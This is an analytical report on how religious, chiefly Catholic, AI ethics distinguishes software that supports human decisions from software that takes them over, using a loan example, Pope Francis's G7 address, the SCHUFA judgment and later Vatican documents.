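# Decision support and decision delegation in religious AI ethics

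## What separates an algorithm that advises from one that decides?

Religious AI ethics is the teaching and argument of churches, religious agencies and theologians about artificial intelligence. When they write about courts, hospitals, banks and armies, they generally accept software that helps a person judge but object, with varying force, to software that takes over the judgment. Catholic writing on this distinction comes largely from popes and from the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which also takes part in United Nations diplomacy on weapons. Evangelical and interfaith groups have issued statements too.

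In this report, an algorithm is any software procedure that turns data into an output, whether programmers wrote its rules or it derived them from examples. In decision support, the algorithm supplies facts, scores or a recommendation, and a person determines the outcome. In decision delegation, the algorithm's output determines the outcome, by rule or in practice. Delegation is de facto when a person formally decides but the output almost always determines the outcome, as when an institution keeps a human signature on every form but lets the software determine nearly every result. The final decision is the act that gives an outcome its effect, such as signing a refusal or ordering a strike.

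Pope Francis used almost the same phrase when he addressed G7 leaders in June 2024. In the speech, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he discussed programs that help judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. Such a program uses the type of offence, behaviour in prison and a psychological assessment to predict whether the prisoner will reoffend, and may also draw on ethnic origin, schooling and credit rating. A judge still rules on the request, but Francis warned that there is at times a danger of "de facto delegating to a machine the last word" on what happens to the prisoner.

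### One loan, five arrangements

A loan decision is easier to analyze than a prison sentence. Suppose Marta, a self-employed courier, asks a bank for €12,000 to replace her van, and a loan officer called Jonas handles her application.

The bank might use software only to gather facts. The program puts Marta's account history, debts and tax returns into one file, which Jonas reads before he decides. This is the simplest form of decision support, but the software still has some influence because Jonas cannot weigh what the file leaves out, such as a delivery contract that starts next month.

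Or the bank might have the software estimate Marta's chance of repaying on time, perhaps at 71%. Jonas still has to decide whether 71% is high enough for this loan and whether anything about Marta makes that estimate unreliable.

Going a step further, the software recommends an outcome. "Refuse" appears on the screen, and nothing happens until Jonas approves it.

The bank could also let the software act unless Jonas objects within a set time, such as two hours. If he goes home ill, the software then sends Marta a refusal, whereas her application would wait for him if the bank required his approval.

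Finally, the software may act alone. Marta presses a button and receives a refusal within seconds, without anyone at the bank opening her file. People set the policy when a board bought the system and a manager chose the cut-off score, but the software's output determines the result in her case.

This ladder simplifies one from engineering psychology. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far to automate each. It distinguishes four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Its ten-level scale for selecting decisions runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts without regard to the human. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and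 at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto. In Marta's bank, gathering facts and scoring automate the acquisition and analysis of information. The other arrangements differ in how much of the selecting and acting the bank hands over.

Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Jonas used to assess borrowers, and now he checks the recommendations that appear on his screen. The two jobs may call for different skills and habits.

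### The formal decider and the actual one

When Jonas works from a file with no software recommendation, he normally makes the decision himself, as the bank's rules require. Once the software recommends an outcome, he may no longer be the one who decides, even though the rules still name him as the decider and his signature is still on the file. He might read the file, telephone Marta, hear about the delivery contract and overrule the recommendation. But if he has 240 files to clear in an eight-hour day, he has two minutes for each and might sign whatever the software recommends.

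Asking what Jonas would have done with Marta's file if the screen had shown "approve" is a better test of whether he makes the decisions than counting how often he agrees with the software. If he would have signed the approval too, the recommendation settled the matter and he supplied only the formal act. The decision was his if he would have refused her anyway. His rate of agreement can't distinguish these cases, because an officer who accepts 98 recommendations in 100 may be signing without checking, or may have checked every file and found the software right 98 times.

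Under the objection rule the gap can widen, because doing nothing counts as consent. If Jonas never opens Marta's file, the refusal takes effect when the deadline passes, and the bank's records will still show an officer who had the power to stop it and chose not to.

The rubber-stamp objection is that required human approval is often a formality in which nobody exercises judgment. If that is right, the software's output can still determine the result in almost every case, even under a rule that a human must make the final decision. Psychologists have studied how often people approve this way under the name of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong or to miss what it fails to flag.

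*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, suggests that the gap can open even earlier, at the stage of scoring. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the Court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she believed to be wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its business partners, who made the actual contractual decisions, so by its own account it provided only decision support.

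The CJEU did not accept this. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court found that the score itself met all of these conditions. It relied on a finding by the German court that referred the case, that banks refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court held that producing a score is already a decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. The regulation then prohibits producing the score unless one of its exceptions applies.

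Part of the reasoning was practical. If the judges had treated the score as mere preparation, the agency would not have owed OQ an account of the logic involved, because it would not have made the decision. The bank would have made the decision, but it generally could not have given her that account because it did not have the information.

A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional law, points out that treating the score as a decision depends heavily on the German court's factual finding about what banks do. If banks turned away only a third of applicants with low scores, the formula and the numbers would be the same, but the argument for calling the score a decision would be far weaker. So nobody can classify an algorithm as advisory without knowing what people do with its output.

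The Court was interpreting a law that protects individuals, and it read "decision" broadly to cover acts that seriously affect a person. It did not hold that a score deliberates, so a theologian who believes that only persons can decide anything can still accept the judgment.

### Cause, authority and answerability

Part of the difficulty is that "who decided?" can mean three things: what caused the refusal, who had the authority to settle the matter, or who is answerable for the refusal and so must explain it, correct it if it was wrong, and take the blame.

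The bank's refusal to lend to Marta has many causes, including a payment she missed two years ago, the records of thousands of earlier borrowers, the manager's cut-off and Jonas's click. The bank's rules determine who has the authority to decide. The bank as a whole may be answerable for the refusal, even if none of its staff looked at her file.

Religious writers often don't separate making a decision from being responsible for it. For example, *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence from the Holy See's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education, defines a moral agent as someone who exercises freedom in decisions and accepts their consequences. Elsewhere it starts from the premise that "full moral causality" belongs only to personal agents and, within a few sentences, turns to who should bear responsibility. On medicine, it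 states that treatment decisions and the weight of responsibility they entail must both stay with the human person.

There is a good reason for the habit. In an ordinary human act, the three questions have the same answer, because the person who freely acts causes the act, has the power to decide it, and answers for it. With software the answers differ, so it matters a great deal which question a text addresses. The two dicasteries write that people who use AI and follow its results are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". Here they take delegation as given and say who answers for it. A bank with a fully automated loan desk could meet that requirement by accepting the blame for every wrongful refusal. Accepting blame would not satisfy their sentence on medical treatment, which rules out delegation itself. On social and economic decisions, which would include Marta's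 loan, they ask only for caution about delegating judgments to algorithms. The statement "humans must remain responsible" therefore does not, by itself, ban automated decisions.

The opposite mismatch is also possible, and worse for Jonas, because he answers for an outcome he did little to bring about. The bank names him as the decider but gives him two minutes a file, then points to his signature when a refusal turns out to be unlawful.

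*Antiqua et Nova* uses "decide" in more than one sense. At one point it describes AI as performing tasks, achieving goals or "making decisions" based on quantitative data. Later it quotes Francis's contrast between machines, which choose, and human beings, who can decide. A footnote explains that terms for what AI does are figurative. This removes the outright contradiction, but readers must still work out which sense applies in each passage.

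### How much weight the documents carry

Religious documents on AI also differ in authority. An encyclical, a pastoral letter that the pope sends to all Catholic bishops to pass on to the faithful, may be binding in a way that a speech is not. The Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight*, a University of Notre Dame primer on papal documents, places encyclicals within the pope's ordinary teaching authority and credits them with significant doctrinal weight. Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on social justice.

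A doctrinal note such as *Antiqua et Nova* comes from the pope's officials but still carries some of his authority. *Donum Veritatis* (1990), from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith (now called a dicastery), says that the congregation's documents share in the pope's ordinary teaching when he expressly approves them. Francis approved *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025 and ordered its publication.

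A papal address, such as the G7 speech, can be much less formal. The categories are not fully separate, however. When the dicasteries quoted Francis's G7 remarks on choosing and deciding in their note, they gave those remarks a firmer standing than they had in the speech alone.

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith asks Catholics to give "religious submission of will and intellect" to teaching, such as that in these texts, that the Church does not put forward as definitive. This is more than polite attention but less than the assent of faith. The Congregation also concedes that Church authorities sometimes speak on questions where solid principles are mixed with "contingent and conjectural elements", and that telling them apart may take time. AI is surely such a question. Francis told the G7 that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts", a claim about what software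 can do that later systems have made outdated. His view that people should keep the power to decide about their own lives does not depend on that claim.

Evangelical texts work differently, because Baptist congregations govern themselves. "Messengers" sent by local churches adopted the Southern Baptist Convention's resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* at the denomination's 2023 annual meeting in New Orleans. According to The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, a resolution expresses the majority opinion of the messengers at one meeting and binds no church unless the congregation affirms it. A resolution also doesn't direct the denomination's agencies to act. One of them, the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, defines a resolution as an expression of opinion or concern, unlike a motion, which calls for action.

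In 2019, the same commission had released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, which by the ERLC's count had more than 70 signatories from various sectors of society. A signed statement's influence depends on who signed it and how persuasive its arguments are. It commits the people who signed it, but other evangelicals are free to ignore it.

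## What did Pope Francis mean by saying that machines choose and humans decide?

Pope Francis was the first pope to address the G7 leaders, which he did on 14 June 2024 at Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy. He brought two versions of his speech and told the leaders he would read only the short one. Speakers had limited time, America Magazine (2024) reported, but the full text went into the official record.

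The Holy See Press Office (2024) published an Italian working transcript of the delivered speech after the prepared text. Both versions contrast choosing with deciding, but only the prepared text includes the reference to Greek philosophy, the software that helps judges rule on home confinement, and the remarks on generative AI. The leaders could therefore read the warning about "de facto delegating to a machine the last word", but they did not hear Francis say it.

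Some Italian commentators doubted that the technical parts were his own. *PAPA AL G7/ E intelligenza artificiale*, in Il Sussidiario, remarked that the pope was no technician and that someone else had clearly written large parts of the speech. Fontana (2024), in *Il papa al G7, un'occasione persa* ("a missed opportunity"), noted the prepared text's long and very technical digressions. But popes routinely work with drafters, and Francis made the argument his own by delivering and publishing it.

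### The argument in the address

A machine, Francis said, makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inferences. Human beings "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding". With the explanation from the prepared text filled in, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A machine selects among options by applying criteria or statistics.
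2. A decision takes more than selection. It "demands a practical evaluation", and for that people need wisdom.
3. People who lose the ability to decide about themselves and their own lives face "a future without hope".
4. So decision-making must always stay with the human person, and people must keep control over the choices that AI programs make.

This wisdom is phronesis, usually translated as prudence or practical wisdom, the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case. Jonas, the loan officer, needs it to judge whether Marta's new delivery contract outweighs a payment she missed two years ago, because he can't settle the question with a rulebook.

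Francis also called a decision "a more strategic element of a choice". Taken literally, this makes deciding a part of choosing, so it is unclear how a machine could choose without deciding. He probably meant that deciding involves weighing what an option is for as well as picking it.

When Pope Francis spoke, he left out phronesis and went straight from the human capacity to decide to the rule that decisions should be left to people, joining the two with "per questa ragione" ("for this reason"). The prepared English text has no such link at that point. In the spoken version, then, his stated reason for the rule is that people can decide and machines can't.

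### Is it true that machines only choose?

The account of machine choice describes credit scoring fairly. Marta's 71% chance of repaying on time is a statistical estimate, and the bank's cut-off is a well-defined criterion. The dispute is over whether anything software does counts as deciding.

Forty-five years before the G7 speech, the philosopher James Moor argued that a machine could decide. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) separates a narrow sense of "making a decision", which is just selecting a course of action, from a broad sense that includes investigating and evaluating the options first. A coin toss can produce a decision only in the narrow sense. Moor's example of the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and adjusted the formula's weights as it played more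 games. It went on to beat a human champion. Moor argued that using a formula did not disqualify the program, since a human player could use the same one, only much more slowly. He argued that its lack of consciousness did not disqualify it either, because people often decide what to wear, or when to change lanes, without noticing that they have decided anything.

Francis could reply that somebody else set the goal of winning at checkers. Practical wisdom includes judging which goals matter in a given situation and how much, and no one had asked Samuel's program to decide whether to let a child win. Moor would have accepted part of this, because he too wanted people to keep control of basic goals and values, but he thought that even hard cases could be tested. Where experts disagree about what counts as a correct answer, he proposed examining the reasons a system gives as well as its record.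 MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using more than 200 rules and could show which rules had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

This disagreement is partly about words. In 1976, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum drew nearly the same distinction as Francis, but with the words reversed. According to SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his book of that name, Weizenbaum treated deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which makes us human. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith prefers the terms "reckoning" and "judgment". *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) recounts his argument that human intelligence is of a different order from even the most powerful calculation. All three men contrast calculation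 with judgment, so an objection only to Francis's vocabulary does little to weaken his distinction.

Francis's view is more open to challenge on practical wisdom. Aristotle held that people acquire it through experience and can't simply be taught it. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) argues from this that a machine might gain practical wisdom by learning, even if nobody can program it in advance. Francis distinguished wisdom from statistical inference, but if wisdom comes from experience with many cases, a system that learns from many cases is at least learning in the right kind of way.

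A defender of Francis can answer that the experience Aristotle had in mind comes from living a life in which things can go badly for you, whereas a credit model has only the records of other people's lives. Phronesis is also a virtue, which Aristotle distinguished from cleverness, the skill of reaching any goal, good or bad. These are serious replies, but they commit the defender to saying that a system would still lack wisdom even if it reached the same verdicts as a wise judge for reasons that looked equally good. The defender would then have to explain why the missing wisdom should matter to the prisoner.

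The contrast also presents people favorably. Francis said that human beings are *capable* of deciding, and Jonas has that capacity even when he doesn't use it, as when he has two minutes for each file and signs whatever the screen recommends.

### The claim about generative AI

Francis claimed that generative AI develops no new analyses or concepts. In the prepared text, he explained that such software only repeats what it finds, and treats a notion as more valid the more often it finds it. Mathematical results in 2026 have made this account outdated.

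On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no practical algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximation. The software had no existing proof to repeat. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years and found much of the AI's version unclear on first reading. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, described how the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis the next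 month, working with Anthropic's model Claude.

Quanta Magazine reported the AI-aided discovery of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. This result also bears on the charge of repetition, because software that could only reinforce what it had read would have repeated the paper's conclusion.

Francis's argument about deciding doesn't depend on his claim about generative AI. He made that claim in discussing education, where he feared that students would mistake repetition for thought. The case for human decisions rests on practical wisdom, and producing a proof is weak evidence of it. A computer can check step by step whether a proof is valid, but nobody can check in that way whether a prisoner should go home. Still, the episode shows the risk of defending human decisions by listing what machines can't do, since this item on the list lasted about two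 years.

### What the address forbids

If by definition only persons can "decide", then nobody can hand a decision to a machine, and nobody can break the rule that decisions must stay with people. Francis clearly thought that people could break it, since he feared that we would doom people "to depend on the choices of machines".

Pope Francis is best read as objecting to a machine's choice taking effect where a person ought to have decided. When Marta presses a button and gets an automatic refusal, the software has chosen, in his terms, and the problem is that nobody has decided.

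That makes the address coherent, but it leaves open which decision a human must make. In the Italian Catholic magazine Il Regno (2026), Piero Stefani pointed out that entrusting a decision to a machine always depends on an earlier human decision, though he wondered in a parenthesis how free that earlier decision was. At Marta's bank, the board and the manager who set the cut-off made such decisions. If those were enough, a fully automated loan desk would already satisfy Francis. He must have wanted someone to decide about the particular person, although he did not say so explicitly when he drew the contrast.

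The word "always" is also a problem. Francis said that decision-making must always be left to the human person, and he made no exception for routine automation such as spam filters or anti-lock brakes. Tulloch's *Pope to G7*, a report for the Holy See's own news service, reports him as saying that *important* decisions must always be left to people. That qualification is reasonable, and most readers probably supply it without noticing. But it isn't in the text, and adding it would require some account of which decisions are important.

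### Ability or authority

Moor considered the objection that computers never decide anything because people merely use them to decide. He thought it confused the ability to make decisions with the power to make them. Many Americans may have the ability to make presidential decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Francis's statement can likewise be read as being about either the ability to decide or the power to decide.

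On the first reading, Francis's rule is that people should decide because they have practical wisdom and software doesn't. The phrase "for this reason" in the spoken version and the appeal to phronesis in the prepared one both favour this reading. But if it is right, the rule holds only as long as software lacks practical wisdom. Moor regarded the limits of computer decision-making as an empirical question, and he thought that nobody in 1979 knew what they were.

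On the second reading, people should decide because the authority to settle another person's fate belongs with people, however well a machine might do it. Weizenbaum held this view. In a passage that Moor quotes, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, but said that "they ought not be given such tasks". Part of his worry was accountability. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he foresaw in 1972 that people would find it hard to contest a computer's decision because no human would be responsible for it any longer. This reading best fits what Francis says about human control, human dignity, and what must be "left to" people.

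Francis seems to have held both views without separating them. A week after the summit, according to USCCB's *AI* (2024), he questioned machines' ability by asking experts at a Vatican conference whether we really want to go on "calling 'intelligence' that which is not intelligent". He then raised the matter of who is in charge by asking whether misusing the word was already a surrender to "technocratic power". At the same conference, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advised Francis on AI, spoke of people being enriched by AI tools while "maintaining the control of the process". In his commentary on the address, Benanti (2024) stressed keeping human beings at the centre.

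The authority reading is the stronger of the two because it holds up against the mathematics of 2026 and explains why Francis would worry about a judge who keeps her title while software settles her cases. But Moor's article exposes a gap in it. Moor tested the maxim that computers should never make a decision that humans cannot override. He imagined that computers drove cars far more safely than people, and that accidents rose sharply whenever a passenger took over. There would then be a persuasive moral case for not letting passengers override the car. Anyone who thinks authority must stay with people regardless has to explain either why that is worth the extra deaths or why driving is different from sentencing.

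Human responsibility alone does not show that a person must make each decision. Moor agreed that computers are not morally or legally responsible ("One cannot sue a computer"), and concluded that people have a continuing duty to ask how competent a system is and why it should be used at all. A bank could accept that duty and still automate its loan decisions. Francis relied instead on human dignity, and in the prepared text he referred readers to the Vatican's 2024 declaration on the subject. He did not argue in the address itself that dignity requires a human decision in each case.

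Francis's remark about a future without hope concerns people's ability to decide "about themselves and their lives". That supports letting patients choose their treatment and workers their jobs. It gives less direct support for leaving decisions to judges and loan officers, who decide about other people. A prisoner who asks to serve his sentence at home depends on someone else's choice, whether a judge or a program makes it. One could argue that the prisoner keeps some say in his own life only if he can plead with someone who can change her mind. That argument would extend the remark to decisions about other people, but Francis does not make it in the speech.

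### The judge and the prisoner

In his discussion of home confinement, Francis warned against giving the last word to programs "designed to help judges". So he had recognised that a human decision can be nominal, because a judge can remain part of the procedure without actually making the decision.

Francis also suggested how this happens. He said people feel "an irresistible temptation" to draw general conclusions, even about human nature, from the specific answers that software gives. He also described a subconscious assumption that results from a calculating mechanism are certain and universal. This resembles what psychologists call automation bias, though he cited no experiments and did not say how often judges show this bias.

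He made two further complaints about the software. One is that its categories can contain prejudice. Belonging to an ethnic group, or having failed to pay a parking fine years earlier, will affect whether a prisoner gets home confinement. This is an objection to bad inputs, and a court could partly meet it by removing them or testing the program for bias, without giving the judge a larger role.

Francis's other point is that human beings "are always developing" and can surprise us, which a machine cannot take into account. As a claim about prediction, this is too strong. A program can revise its estimate when a prisoner's behaviour improves, and a 30% risk of reoffending leaves room for surprise. Judges can't foresee surprises either. The point works better as a claim about how to treat someone. A judge who has read the estimate can still decide to give the prisoner a chance, knowing that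 he may let her down. Stefani's essay similarly says that every decision involves trust and risk, because people can foresee and control only a small part of what follows. He added that decisions made for the sake of good sometimes turn out harmful, which is one reason repentance and forgiveness are among the highest human acts.

### From the peace message to the G7

Francis (2023) had set out much of this material six months before the summit in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He wrote that algorithms offer only "statistical approximations" of the future and that an "inaccessible residue" of reality will always escape measurement. The prepared G7 text cites that section for its claim that AI can examine only what people have put into numbers.

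The peace message contains an earlier, broader version of the home-confinement example. Francis warned that AI systems could come to determine a mortgage applicant's reliability, a candidate's suitability for a job, a convict's chance of reoffending, and the right to asylum or social assistance. His main concern was that, with fewer people between the system and the outcome, a single flaw could harm many applicants and then spread into wider inequality. He also wrote that algorithms must not set aside "compassion, mercy and forgiveness", or remove the possibility of a person changing and leaving the past behind. This is the moral basis for what he later wrote about prisoners who surprise us.

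The message does not contrast choosing with deciding or mention phronesis. The nearest passage concerns weapons, where Francis wrote that the human capacity for moral judgment is "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and cannot be reduced to programming a machine. He concluded that weapon systems need "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". At the G7, he called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and extended the demand for human control to the choices of AI programs in general.

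## Which decisions do later Catholic documents reserve for people?

Pope Francis told the G7 leaders that decision-making must always stay with people, but he did not say which decisions he meant. Two later documents are more specific. *Antiqua et Nova*, the doctrinal note of January 2025, discusses medicine, employment, war and other fields separately. Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published on 25 May 2026.

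Neither document lists all the reserved decisions in one place. The relevant sentences are far apart and differ a good deal in strength, so quoting only one as the Catholic view of automated decisions can mislead. The table shows the sentences side by side.

| Document and paragraph | Subject | Position | Room for delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Antiqua et Nova* 44 | Decisions made using AI | "Ultimate responsibility" rests with human decision-makers | Yes, if someone answers for the result |
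| *Antiqua et Nova* 46 | Following AI's results | Users answer for "the power they have delegated" | Yes; the wording assumes that people delegate |
| *Antiqua et Nova* 70 | Work | AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment" | Little, though no outright ban |
| *Antiqua et Nova* 74 | Treatment of patients | Decisions and responsibility stay with people | None |
| *Antiqua et Nova* 94 | Social and economic judgments about people | Be "cautious about delegating" | Yes, with care |
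| *Magnifica Humanitas* 99 | The nature of machines | Machines lack conscience | Gives a reason, sets no rule |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* 102 | Sensitive decisions | They risk being "fully delegated" | Partial delegation left open |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* 103 | Selection | Warns of selection with nobody responsible | Depends on who answers for it |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* 104 | Technology | Tools are not neutral | Sets no rule |
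| *Magnifica Humanitas* 198 | Lethal or "otherwise irreversible" decisions | Machines must not make them | None |

### Keeping someone answerable

According to paragraph 44 of the note, deep neural networks, which learn patterns through many layers of calculation, can reach solutions in ways that people find hard to follow. The consequences may appear only in the medium or long term, when it may be difficult to establish who was at fault. The dicasteries therefore ask that human decision-makers bear ultimate responsibility and that there be accountability at each stage of the process.

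A bank that fully automated its loan decisions could meet this requirement if it recorded who bought the software, who set the cut-off and who must correct a wrongful refusal. The requirement would still rule out a bank in which every department blamed another.

In paragraph 46, the dicasteries quote Francis's line that human beings are capable of deciding in their hearts but, surprisingly, do not go on to ban delegation. They hold users responsible for the power they have delegated, list qualities that the algorithms should have, such as security and transparency, and demand that companies and other legal entities stay accountable.

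People can be held responsible for something they should never have done, so the sentence doesn't prove that the dicasteries approve of delegation, but they don't criticise it there either. They also treat "delegated" power and AI that can "assist humans in making decisions" as if they were the same arrangement. At Marta's bank they are different, and Jonas's job depends on which one is used.

The dicasteries ask for more than an admission of liability. In paragraph 47, they describe responsibility as care for others, which is "more than simply accounting for results achieved". A bank that compensated every wrongly refused applicant would have accounted for its results, but it might not have checked whether its cut-off was shutting out couriers with irregular incomes. Caring for applicants in this way is a heavier duty than paying damages, but the bank could fulfil it by studying thousands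 of refusals together, without having a person decide each one.

### Caution about credit, and the worker's own judgment

On social and economic decisions, the note takes its rule from Francis, who advised caution about delegating judgments to algorithms that process data on a person's makeup and past behaviour. The passage is about social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct, characteristics or history. Francis's reasons were that organisations often collect the data secretly, that social prejudice can contaminate the data, and that people should not be denied the opportunity to change because of their past.

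A lender could deal with the first of these complaints by using only records that Marta hands over herself. It could reduce the effect of prejudice by testing the model on different groups of borrowers. The complaint about the past is harder to engineer away, because a credit model has little besides the past to go on. Even so, "cautious" allows for degrees. A cautious bank might let software approve loans and send every proposed refusal to Jonas, on the theory that an applicant who gets the money seldom needs someone to plead with. (It would have to watch for borrowers who can't afford what the software grants them.)

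Paragraph 65 of the note offers a better argument for keeping Jonas. The dicasteries warn there that turning the economy and finance over "entirely" to digital technology could mean losing solutions that people find by talking to each other. Suppose Marta tells Jonas that she could manage with a used van at €8,000. Software that rules on a request for €12,000 may never take this into account, and a form may have no box for it. The benefit comes from the conversation, so having a person sign the refusal would not provide it.

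The note's best-known phrase, that AI should "assist, not replace, human judgment", appears in the part about work. The dicasteries have just quoted Francis on work as a path to growth and personal fulfilment, and they go on to object to reducing workers to "cogs in a machine". Read in this context, the rule mainly protects the person who judges. Jonas would have a complaint if the bank reduced him to clicking "approve" all day, even if the software's recommendations were all correct. Marta's complaint would be about how the bank treated her, and the rule protects her only indirectly.

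The phrase could still be read as a general principle, but it would then be too broad to settle a case. In the note's conclusion, the dicasteries write that AI should only complement human intelligence, not replace its richness. A program that drafts Jonas's letters complements his intelligence, and so, in a sense, does one that takes over all the small loans so that he can concentrate on the difficult ones.

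### Why medicine gets a stricter rule

In medicine the language changes. Decisions about treatment "should never be delegated to AI", even if someone accepts the blame afterwards.

The dicasteries justify this by saying that health professionals are responsible for the well-being of the people in their care and must use all their skill and intelligence when making choices for them, while respecting their dignity and informed consent. They add in paragraph 73 that replacing the relationship between patient and carer with a machine would risk deepening the loneliness that often comes with illness.

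These are good reasons for having a doctor, but most of them apply to other professions as well. A judge's decisions also affect people's lives and ought to draw on all her intelligence, yet the note has no section on courts. Francis's main example at the G7 was a prisoner who asks to serve his sentence at home. The closest rule for him in *Antiqua et Nova* is the advice to be cautious about judging people by their data. It is strange that a patient with a mild infection should have firmer protection than this prisoner. Perhaps the dicasteries thought that the bond between doctor and patient is itself part of the healing, a reason that would not apply to a judge and a prisoner, but they don't compare the two cases.

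The rule is also hard to apply literally. Doctors implant defibrillators that detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock, sometimes while the patient is asleep. If a future model used AI to recognise the rhythm, it would be sensible to say that the doctor still made the treatment decision when she examined the patient, recommended the device, obtained his consent and chose its settings. A human decision can cover many later actions by a machine. The important thing seems to be that somebody considered this particular patient, whereas nobody at an automated loan desk has considered Marta's case.

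In a neighbouring paragraph on rationing, the dicasteries reject using AI to determine who gets treatment "based predominantly on economic measures or metrics of efficiency". The objection is to the standard, so it would apply equally to a human administrator who ranked patients by cost.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics academy, and FIAMC, an international federation of Catholic doctors' associations, restate the treatment rule in clinical terms in their *Statement for the International Congress AI and Medicine* (2025). The statement accepts AI for recognising patterns, sorting patients by risk and supporting decisions, provided the software stays subordinate to the physician's clinical reasoning.

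The statement sets stricter requirements for doctors than the note does. The Academy and FIAMC warn physicians against being "hypnotized by the fascination with technological results" and insist that they always question AI recommendations. They also want doctors to be able to understand and explain how a system produced its advice. A doctor who signed off on every recommendation without questioning it could claim to have kept the decision in human hands, as the note requires, but she would not meet the statement's requirements. Questioning recommendations takes time, which a hospital that bought the software to shorten appointments may not provide.

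The statement is more precise than the note about liability. It distinguishes a doctor's improper use of the system from errors that are "only and exclusively attributable" to the hospital or the AI company. This is fair to doctors, but it also means that the person who decides on a treatment will not always be the one held responsible for a bad result, even though the note treats the decision and its weight of responsibility together.

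### What does "fully delegated" leave open?

The reason Leo's encyclical gives, in paragraph 99, is that machines lack conscience. The dicasteries had made a similar point in their note, writing that only a human being is self-aware enough to hear and follow the voice of conscience. A new mathematical proof could not refute this claim, as it could Francis's claim about generative AI. Elsewhere, the dicasteries hedged a related claim, writing that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment".

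But a machine's lack of conscience doesn't by itself show that a decision should be reserved for people. Thermostats have no conscience, and nobody minds letting them control the heating. Someone making this argument must also show that some decisions require conscience and identify which ones.

In paragraph 102, Leo calls these decisions "sensitive" and worries that people may come to delegate them fully. "Fully" could refer to what the rules provide or to what happens in practice. If it refers to the rules, the warning stops applying to a bank as soon as it requires Jonas's click, whereas if it refers to practice, the warning would still apply even though Jonas spends two minutes on each file. The practical reading is better, and it fits both Francis's warning about "de facto" delegation and the European judgment on SCHUFA's scores.

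Even on that reading, much partial delegation remains. Suppose the software decides 90 out of every 100 applications on its own and passes the 10 hardest to Jonas. The bank has fully delegated those 90 decisions, though not its lending as a whole. If Marta is among the 90, Jonas's care with the other 10 does not help her. A rule that protects individuals has to apply to each case, so it would be better to read "fully" as applying to each decision.

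Paragraph 102 also describes a danger, which is weaker than a prohibition. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, a commentary on an ecumenical website, stresses that the encyclical is the more authoritative document. The flat ban on delegating medical treatment therefore comes from the less authoritative text, while the pope's encyclical warns only of a risk in sensitive decisions generally. The two are compatible, since a warning about many decisions does not cancel a ban on delegating some of them. Neither text bans automated lending.

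Paragraph 103 adds a concern about selection for which nobody is responsible, which is separate from the concern about full delegation in paragraph 102. A bank could automate every refusal and still name a director who answers for them, which would address the concern in 103 but not the one in 102. Conversely, five people could handle Marta's file with none of them responsible for the outcome.

### Tools that shape the judgment

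The dicasteries anticipated paragraph 104's statement that tools are not neutral when they wrote in the note that products reflect the worldview of their developers, owners, users and regulators. When Marta's file leaves out her delivery contract, Jonas still makes the final decision, but someone else has already chosen much of what he will consider.

The American technologist Tom Golway raises this point against the encyclical. Golway (2026) praised it as serious and ambitious in *Toward a Living Doctrine for Complex Adaptive AI Systems*, the first part of a three-part response. In the last part, published by the New York Academy of Sciences, he argued that preserving human agency is "a matter of architecture" as well as principle, because how people build a system determines which kinds of human judgment stay meaningful within it. He wants communities, schools and civil society to influence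 what AI systems absorb, before developers make the critical design decisions.

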